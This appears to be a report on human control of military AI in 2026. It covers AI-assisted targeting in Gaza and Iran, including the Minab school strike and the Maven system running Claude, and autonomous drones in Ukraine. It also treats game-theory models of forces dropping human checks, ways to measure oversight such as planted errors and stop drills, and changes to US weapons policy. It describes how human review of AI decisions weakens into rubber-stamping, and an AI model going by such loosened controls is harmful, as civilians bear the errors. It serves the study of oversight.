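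The Octopus interceptor does not need human approval for each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass drone attack could cause more civilian and military deaths than letting the interceptor fire under rules set in advance. The argument is persuasive for a weapon that attacks only uncrewed drones, although the article does not report how often Octopus has hit the wrong target.

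It is unclear how widely either army uses autonomy. Ukrainian officials say that by the end of 2025 drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets their forces destroyed, but this includes drones that a pilot flew all the way to impact. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare, and that most autonomous functions help a drone finish its attack, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. Ukraine was buying attack drones by the million, and even if it bought only two million, the kits would have equipped less than 2% of them. Other companies supply similar equipment, and nobody seems to have published a reliable total for 2026.

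Reports of armed robots can also make the war sound more autonomous than it is. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days, which officials called a first in modern warfare. Soldiers reloaded the robots every 48 hours and controlled them remotely, so people were removed from danger but still chose the targets.

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, aims first to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually to make the drones fully autonomous. Operators are in great danger near the front, where Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts them. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Moving operators farther from the front protects them, but it also lengthens the control link and gives the enemy more places to break it, which makes guidance that works without a link more attractive.

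Claims about autonomous Russian weapons rest heavily on Ukrainian intelligence, which has a stake in how those weapons are seen but also has access to the wreckage. It lists an Nvidia computer module powerful enough for image recognition among the parts of the V2U attack drone, which makes it plausible that the V2U can find its own targets. Investigators would need a drone's software or mission records to know whether it did so in a particular attack, because an operator may have chosen the target before losing contact with the drone.

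### AI in the US targeting of Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff find and rank targets and coordinate attacks.

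Maven also runs Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (March 2026) cites anonymous people familiar with the operations who said Claude had become central to the campaign. The Wall Street Journal listed its uses as intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) rightly objects that these phrases explain very little. Claude might have been proposing places to bomb or estimating casualties, and nobody is required to disclose which.

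Some accounts are more specific than their evidence allows. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The campaign hit about the same number that day. If both figures are right, people either rejected almost none of the suggestions or replaced the ones they rejected with other targets. Someone may also have confused the suggestions with the strikes. The Pentagon has not published the number of rejected suggestions, which would be better evidence of human control than either figure.

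*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff in past conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to people involved in a Pentagon inquiry.

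Those minutes went into preparing a list, so they are not comparable with the 20 seconds in Gaza. The average of one strike every 86 seconds, from a thousand strikes in a day, is not a measure of review time either, because many people work at once and they had prepared some targets before the war. How long an American commander took to approve a strike remains unknown.

The US military says that people stayed in charge. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesperson for Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Manson that the tools "assist human experts in a rigorous process". AI supposedly gave analysts more time for verification by doing the initial screening. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Nothing published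 contradicts Cooper. But the inquiry's findings about one target suggest that, for that target at least, analysts did not spend the saved time on verification.

Two accounts mention autonomous weapons, but neither explains how the weapons chose their targets. The Cipher Brief writes that both sides used thousands of cheap semi-autonomous attack drones, and a founder of Anduril said the company's systems, mainly for defence against aircraft and drones, were in use.

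### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while the Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Tehran has claimed that more than 175 children and teachers were killed, according to L'Orient Today's *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026).

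A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have given it, so the missiles did not choose the school. If AI contributed, it did so earlier, while staff were building and checking the target list.

The land had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 builders had walled off the school and given it separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A US intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database of targets. The Decoder's headline describes this record as "a note saying one was a school", but Bloomberg's account mentions only remarks about modifications to the site.

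The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years late. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, so the school was still listed as a military facility when planners loaded it into Maven with other possible targets. It became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

Later checks might have caught the mistake. An optional procedure called target vetting examines whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone did it. A specialist in preventing civilian harm could also have reviewed the site, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that do this work, and Central Command's team had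 shrunk from ten people to one. According to officials involved in the inquiry, no such specialist reviewed Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve the team. The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school, but it would have had a fair chance, since a playground was visible from space.

The officials also said that some staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This sounds like an error of omission caused by automation bias. Their reason for expecting such warnings is not known. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked exactly as the contract required while its users wrongly believed that it checked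 for these problems.

None of this establishes that AI caused the strike. The wrong label was in the database long before Maven used it, and people approved the target. The New Indian Express finds nothing in the reporting to show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The narrower claim that reliance on AI was one of several failures has some support from anonymous officials who have worked on the inquiry. They are well placed to know, but outsiders cannot read the report to see how much weight it gives each failure.

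United Nations investigators were able to assign responsibility for the strike without reaching a conclusion about AI. In September 2026 an independent fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was indiscriminate and a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission considered the failure to verify the target worse than negligence, because US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable".

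The mission reported that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the Pentagon officials in Bloomberg's account described an old label that nobody had corrected. Both may have contributed. Updating a database would prevent only an error about the building, and planners would still need to check a report that a particular person was inside it. The Pentagon's own findings could resolve the difference.

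The Pentagon has not released them. The officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. It was still secret on 26 November, according to O'Connor. The Pentagon says the investigation continues, and a senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the department to give a congressional committee the report within 30 days of completion. As described, the bill would let the department delay by not declaring the report complete.

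Palantir has given Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. NDTV reports that targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing targets with public maps. That might well have flagged the school at Minab, so the case can support arguments for either more or less software. But if staff again assume that the software checks everything, a site missing from public maps would be in the same danger as before.

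### Control under pressure

O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and advised the US government on reducing civilian harm. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that copies existing practice can make the same error faster. Lewis also argues that a military cannot know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of the operations they support.

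The main difficulty with these cases is telling whether AI made errors more common, because American forces made similar mistakes before they used these tools at this scale. In August 2021 they misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike, and the crew of the Vincennes had no AI advising them when they shot down an airliner. Answering the question would require comparing attacks planned with and without AI, on similar targets, at a similar pace and under the same rules. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such a comparison.

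The available cases do not show how much Lavender and Maven themselves affected the number of deaths, because several things changed together. Israeli officers say the army accepted more civilian deaths per target in the same weeks that it began relying on Lavender. In the Iran campaign, planners had to deliver a huge first-day attack, had very few specialists in civilian harm, and used Maven for much of the work. Removing Lavender or Maven and changing nothing else might have saved many lives or hardly any.

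Secrecy and anonymous witnesses add to the uncertainty and can skew accounts in different directions. Officers who regret what they did may be more willing to talk to a journalist than officers who checked carefully. Officials inside the Pentagon inquiry might prefer to blame software or staffing cuts rather than colleagues. The Israeli and American armed forces hold the records that could refute these accounts, but have mostly answered with general statements about procedure.

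Even so, the evidence is good enough to reject the idea, which officials often encourage, that a strike was under control because a person approved it. In Gaza and Iran, nobody has shown that the armed forces took away the power to refuse a target. The accounts describe weaker preparation for using that power, such as officers no longer reading raw intelligence and planners not consulting a civilian-harm team. These weaknesses are better documented for Minab, where one known error passed through the process, than for Lavender, where the claim covers thousands of decisions but rests on the accounts of six people. In Ukraine, control is lost in a different way, because a pilot may choose a target with great care and still be unable to stop the drone when a civilian car pulls up beside it.

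## Whether military pressure loosens controls and how to detect it

In the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, armed forces faced several pressures at once, so it is hard to say how much each one weakened human control. Different pressures affect different safety switches, and a force can often relieve a pressure without removing the switch it affects.

| Pressure | What it acts on | What the force is tempted to do | A way to keep the switch |
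|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy speed | Approval before firing | Replace consent with a veto | Sensors with a longer range |
| Jamming | The abort command | Let the weapon continue without a link | A cable or a second radio network |
| Too many targets | The review of each target | Glance at each one, or approve groups | More reviewers or fewer targets |
| Too few operators | Supervision during the attack | Give each person more weapons | Training more people |
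| Competition with rivals | Testing and legal review | Field the weapon sooner | An agreement that both sides can verify |
| Long runs without error | The operator's attention | Stop looking closely, then drop the check | Planted errors |

Everything in the last column costs money, people or time, and a force at war is usually short of all of them.

### Speed and jamming

In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, said that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but expect it to match interceptors to missiles within seconds, too fast for a person to decide on each shot. Guetlein was open about the increase in automation, but another official could truthfully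 say before a war that a person approves every shot without revealing how the shield would operate during an attack.

Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a planned Pentagon tool whose alerts should work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or no human at all. The tool should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. If the finished tool supports all three arrangements, a commander could switch between them without buying new equipment.

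The minimum time an operator needs is uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its proposed five-second minimum on research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and gain little after about seven. But part of that research is a laboratory study of drivers, whose task is more familiar than judging a radar track. The group calls its figure a lower bound.

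Jamming can interfere with an abort command, but one Russian drone, the V2U, seems to have no such command. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. From this and the drone's behaviour in flight, CSIS concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. CSIS doesn't accept every claim of this kind. Reports suggested that Russia's Lancet drone had steered itself into a fast boat, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought a person had been flying it.

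Other responses to jamming keep the operator connected. Russian fibre-optic drones can strike more than 30 kilometres away while sending back a clear picture, according to the Atlantic Council. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that some Ukrainian soldiers complained of a shortage of fibre-optic drones that worked reliably at 15 to 20 kilometres.

Cables are impractical for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Russia launches about 5,000 long-range Geran attack drones a month and controlled some of them through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports that when Starlink cut the terminals off, Russian developers hurried to build mesh networks, in which a signal passes from one modem to the next. They presumably replaced the lost link because drones are more useful to an army that can still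 steer them.

### Targets, operators and habit

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon is meanwhile pursuing software to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026). If a tool doubles the number of proposed targets, the same staff can give each one only half as much attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book about civilian systems, describes human approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping at high volume.

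Staff shortages sometimes result from deliberate decisions, such as the cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team. Autonomy has evidently not removed Russia's need for people. The country has probably gone further than most in fielding autonomous drones, but it expects to need a million drone specialists, including civilians, by 2030 and is expanding school and university courses to train them.

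Habit is harder to notice because nobody orders it. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how people might lose control of AI systems. They found that as a system proves useful, its users review its work less critically, lose track of what it has done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The Patriot crews' trust in their system fits this description, although the interviews were not about weapons.

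A reviewer's lapses can speed this up, because missed errors go unrecorded, as with the counter-drone gun. If software makes an error every 20 nights and the reviewer catches only half of them, it will seem to make one every 40 nights, so the software will look more reliable to a careless reviewer than to a careful one.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, think passive monitoring becomes a particular danger once a machine carries out limited tasks under supervision. They recommend compulsory reviews and fixed points at which a person must intervene, which is sensible, though they don't test the proposal. Habit can also lead people to rely less on a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back to their old habits.

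### Competition with rivals

According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said that the country may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Hegseth made the same kind of argument about military AI as a whole in a January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo includes testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

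Directive 3000.09 is a department policy rather than a statute. Hegseth did not mention it, and it leaves waivers of the senior review to the deputy secretary, so it is unclear whether the board has authority over it. The memo's choice of measurements may matter just as much. Officials must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Nobody has to report how many wrong targets a system proposed or how many recommendations people rejected.

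Paperwork can also make approval easier than refusal. Under a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed in September 2026, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delay is dangerous because a base without a working defence can lose people to a cheap drone. But having to sign an explanation for a refusal gives an official who is unsure about a weapon a personal reason to approve it.

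### Pressures that keep controls in place

Fear of killing its own side can lead a military to tighten controls quickly. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which draws on a 2017 study by John Hawley, a tactical director then ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired and shot down a second friendly aircraft. The director either did not know the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. This may help explain why descriptions of these accidents disagree about whether a person approved the launch. The army had added a safety switch within weeks but had not made sure that its users understood it.

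Commanders also want weapons that behave predictably. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* cites a study in which panels from the military, foreign policy, campaign groups and industry most often chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as the values that should govern autonomous weapons. Experience gives people firmer reasons to hold these values than a discussion does. Maven's image software was trained on pictures taken in the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of that country. An officer who has watched software fail like this has a selfish motive for keeping a human check, because the check protects the mission. However, an enemy can more easily trick a predictable weapon.

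Commanders may have to answer in court for an unlawful attack, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process but a weaker reason to give that person enough time to review each strike. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses civilian rules under which a decision escapes some legal duties if a human played any part in it. It argues that organisations then have an incentive to mention a human without explaining what the human does. A military lawyer might similarly insist on a signature for every strike and never ask how long the signer spent reviewing it. Legal exposure would protect the quality of the review only if investigators regularly asked about it.

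Allies could also set conditions, because they control bases, airspace and intelligence that a partner needs. Worries about bombs on allied aircraft helped produce the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent for autonomous weapons is the US-sponsored declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024 but which has no legal force. There seems to be no public case of an ally withholding help until its partner restored a human check.

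### A game with two players

Suppose two rival forces, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop the human check on their weapons. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops the check** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep a check on their weapons. If B keeps its check, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its check, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. A does better by dropping its check in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore drop their checks and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, puts a model in the role of a defence minister negotiating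 with a rival over autonomous strike drones. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

Now suppose that weapons without a human check make errors, such as shooting down their own side's aircraft, that reduce that side's payoff by 1.5.

| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A drops the check** | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

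Each side now does better by keeping the check, whatever the other side does. The threshold is an error penalty of 1, because each side gains exactly 1 by dropping the check. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, from a model of two companies racing to develop AI. In that model, the race can go on forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

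Better weapons can leave both sides worse off. If engineers halve the error cost from 1.5 to 0.75, each side again does better by dropping the check: it gets 3.25 instead of 3 if the other side keeps its check, and 1.25 instead of 1 if the other side drops it. Both sides therefore drop the check and get 1.25 each, whereas they each got 3 with the worse weapons.

The result also depends on whom the errors harm. If they harm only people whose losses neither side counts, the first table applies and both sides drop the check. If both sides instead lose 1.5 as soon as either drops it, perhaps because an accident could start a wider war, each keeps the check only if it trusts the other to do so, a game known as a stag hunt. If B keeps its check, A gets 3 for keeping its own and 2.5 for dropping it. If B drops its check, A gets −0.5 for keeping and 0.5 for dropping. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared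 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that in the race to build human-level AI, a loss that hits every player does not slow any of them down.

Rivals usually meet more than once, which can help them keep their checks. Suppose each round has the payoffs in the first table, and each side keeps its check until the other drops one, then drops its own for good. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, keeping the check is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *p*) in total, and dropping it now is worth 4 + 2*p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Keeping it is at least as good when *p* is one half or more.

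But this works only if each side can see what the other has done. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors measured neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. A human check may be a software setting, so an inspector who sees a weapon in consent mode cannot know whether it will still be in that mode the next day.

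The payoffs are invented, and real officials act on what they believe the payoffs to be. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions the belief that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. If that belief is wrong, the payoff of 4 in the first table does not exist, and a force that drops its check loses that protection and gains nothing. Hegseth's sentence about the risks of moving too slowly is also a claim about the payoffs, since it assumes that errors do less harm than delay.

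### Whose safety the switches protect

In the game, errors discourage a force from dropping its check only if the force itself bears the losses. A force that shoots down its own aircraft loses the aircraft and the crew, but when it kills civilians on the other side, they and their families bear most of the loss. A reasonable hypothesis is that, under equal pressure, forces will keep safety switches that protect their own troops longer than those that protect civilians.

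Some evidence fits. The US Army changed its Patriot procedure between two accidents in the same short invasion. CSIS reports that Russia kept deploying and adjusting the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused. Central Command cut its civilian-harm team before a very large campaign. Other evidence fits less well. Admiral Crowe recommended better displays after the Vincennes killed civilians, while the Patriot problem behind the deaths of friendly aircrew had not been robustly fixed. These cases come from different countries and decades, and they became public for different reasons, so they cannot settle the question.

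A less cynical explanation is that switches that protect troops may last longer because they are cheaper and their failures are easier to see. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded signal, which civilian cars lack. A force also notices a missing aircraft the same day, whereas its mistakes about civilians can stay hidden.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could study a weapon with both kinds of switch, such as a block on firing near friendly units and a no-strike list of schools. They would record when and why officers changed each one, and how many targets the force attacked that day. The two switches should take about the same time to use and rule out about the same number of targets. If the hypothesis is right, officers will loosen the no-strike list first as the pace of attacks rises. The hypothesis is wrong if they loosen both together or loosen the block on firing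 near friendly units first.

Researchers could also compare how long a force took to change its procedures after accidentally killing its own soldiers and after accidentally killing a similar number of civilians, using only accidents that it discovered immediately. They could also check whether commanders relaxed the rules for identifying targets in places where civilians remained after the force's own troops had left. Most of the records needed for this are secret, but a parliamentary committee or a military inspector could ask for them.

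### A thousand recommendations

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe. They advise asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it. In an invented example of how that effect can vary, software recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. Careful reviewers reject 50% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones, while hurried reviewers reject 10% and 1%.

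| Reviewers | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10.0%) |
| Hurried | 10 | 9 | 981 | 90 (9.2%) |
| Careful | 50 | 45 | 905 | 50 (5.5%) |
| Rejecting one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 900 | 90 (10.0%) |

The hurried team leaves 90 wrong targets on the list, almost as many as if nobody had looked, but an official could still say that a person approved every strike, just as with the careful team. Hurrying is appealing because it saves time. Reviewing the whole list takes less than six hours at 20 seconds a target, compared with about 83 hours at the careful team's five minutes a target.

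Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, a theory that separates how well people can tell wrong from right from how willing they are to object. The usual measure of the first is

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong targets rejected) − *z*(share of right targets rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It comes to about 1.6 for the careful team and 1.0 for the hurried one, so hurry has made the reviewers worse at telling targets apart. It has also made them more reluctant to object. Reviewers with the careful team's eye who rejected only 1% of the right targets would catch about 25 of the wrong ones. Of the 40 extra errors that the hurried team lets through, roughly 25 therefore come from reluctance and 15 from poorer judgment.

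More time and better information should help with the judgment. Reluctance needs a different remedy, such as making sure nobody's career suffers for slowing down the queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this protection among the conditions for real authority.

Review also has drawbacks. The careful team rejected 45 valid targets, some of which may have gone on to kill people. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone, and that adding a person lowered performance where the AI was the better judge. A force can only know whether its reviewers help by measuring their effect.

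### What an inspector can measure

All such measurements need a record of each decision. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* gives a system no credit for auditing if no record survives, and full credit only if a body outside the unit can review the record.

Time per decision is the easiest thing to collect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which covers AI agents at financial firms, recommends recording how long approvals take, and treats a system as more autonomous than its official setting if the approvals are a formality. An average can hide rushed decisions. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each of nine targets and 282 seconds on a tenth averages 30 seconds, so inspectors should ask for the shortest times and how common they are. Long times are also weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been looking at something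 else.

When the software is known to make mistakes, it is informative if people reject close to none of its recommendations. A higher rejection rate is ambiguous. In the example, random rejection produced a rate of 10%, while the careful team's was 9.5%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases too. The rate also changes with the software. If only 10 of the 1,000 targets were wrong, the careful reviewers would reject about 55, and nine out of ten of those targets would be valid. A commander might then see the reviewers as a nuisance and have a fair argument for removing them.

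Planted errors are the most direct test. Inspectors add known wrong targets to the queue, make sure that no weapon can act on them, and count how many the reviewers catch. In the example, this would separate the careful team (50%) from both the hurried and the random ones (10%), which neither timing nor rejection rates could do reliably. More planted errors give a more precise estimate. A team that catches 10 out of 20 could have a true rate between about 27% and 73%, while 50 out of 100 narrows the range to between 40% and 60%. The errors also have to resemble real ones. A hospital labelled as a tank is too easy to spot, so an old military building that has become a school is a better test.

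Inspectors can hold surprise drills of the stop command for weapons that attack under human supervision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long a person takes to respond to an alert, how long it takes to regain competent control, and what the system does in the meantime. For a gun, that last measure would be the number of simulated shots it fires after the order to stop. Inspectors should run some drills with the radio jammed. The Patriot accident is a reason to also ask the crew beforehand exactly what will happen when somebody orders the launchers to "ready".

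Waivers are the one measure that American law already requires officials to report. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. An earlier law requires yearly reports until the end of 2029, which were to list waivers with their dates and any lethal autonomous weapons that officials had refused, according to DefenseScoop (2024). A list of refusals would be especially useful, because a review in which officials never refuse a weapon may be a formality.

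However, thirty days is a long time to wait for a report during a war. If officials had issued a waiver at the start of the Iran campaign, Congress might have learned of it only after the heaviest month of strikes. A low count of waivers can also be misleading, because exempt weapons don't need one and officials who widened the exemptions would have fewer waivers to report.

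## How official rules, supplier limits and treaty talks have changed

Congress learns from waiver reports how often officials set a rule aside, but officials can also rewrite the rule. In 2026 the White House and the Pentagon changed, or ordered changes to, several rules on military AI and autonomous weapons. A change loosens human control if it lets weapons attack with less human involvement or reach troops with fewer checks, and tightens control if it does the opposite. Some changes do neither, at least at first, because they only reorganise offices or describe plans.

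### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first directive on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported the following week that its guidelines were meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. These failures included human error, coding mistakes and enemy cyberattacks. Neither the 2012 directive nor the January 2023 version bans any weapon.

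Officials presented the 2023 revision as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz had already told the outlet in May 2022 that the directive's basic approach was sound. The official reason for the update was that technology keeps developing. In the Pentagon news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) quotes an official who expected AI to play an increasing role in a range of systems.

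| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same | Neither |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area | Tighter |
| Use of AI | No specific principles | Must follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Tighter |
| Exempt weapons | Nobody had to record why a weapon was exempt | Somebody must record the reason twice | Tighter |
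| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft could not choose new targets | No such sentence | Slightly looser |
| Supervised defences that skip senior review | Those protecting crewed sites and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles | Looser |
| Requests for a waiver | Officials had to ask jointly | Any one of them may ask | Looser |
| Proof that a weapon is robust | Measures had to "ensure" it | Measures must give "sufficient confidence" | Looser on paper |

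The official description is accurate about the standard of human judgment, which did not change, but less accurate about the exemptions. For example, a supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat needed senior approval under the 2012 text but no longer does. A Pentagon official gave Human Rights Watch reasons for some of the rewording, such as technical accuracy, but these do not explain why the sentence about lost links was removed.

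### Four changes in 2026

The US military's rules changed faster in 2026, and the official reasons were mostly about speed.

| Change | Official reason | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting doctrine, April | Lessons from exercises and wargames, and a forecast of future threats | Neither, though it prepares for looser control |
| Presidential memorandum, June | Bureaucracy had slowed the adoption of AI while rivals pressed ahead | Neither, until a revised directive appears |
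| Counter-drone memorandum, September | Small drones are an urgent threat to bases | Looser approval, same rules for use |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September | War is changing faster than the process that supports it | Neither |

The April doctrine covers how American forces choose targets. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon approved the text without announcing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

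The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior military officers, also pointed to new guidance on reducing civilian harm. That guidance would tighten control if commanders had people to apply it, but the Pentagon's cuts to civilian-harm teams left few specialists.

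The doctrine does not authorise any new weapon, and a drone that chose its own targets would still need the directive's approvals. The doctrine matters because officers plan and buy equipment for the wars it describes. If they build a headquarters around AI that acts first, having people initiate actions again will take more staff and slower procedures, as with the counter-drone gun whose operators can no longer keep up with it.

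### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and wrote that competitors were using military AI with little regard for human oversight.

The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing it. Trump promised "rigorous oversight", but the unclassified text never mentions human judgment, the directive's central standard. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving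 its targets, as long as someone could monitor and correct it, perhaps after its first attack.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive by early December. The January 2023 version is therefore still the one outsiders can use to check an official's claim.

The lack of a public text is weak evidence that nothing has changed, since the Pentagon also kept quiet about the targeting doctrine. Congress should know more, because a law passed for the 2024 budget year requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describe it and explain why it was made, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a new version on the last day allowed, the committees should have heard by early October. The law does not require the committees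 to tell the public.

In a June letter to Hegseth, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks. He also worried that an enemy might trigger an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. He treats safety switches as a military asset, which may persuade people in the Pentagon who are unmoved by appeals to the law of war.

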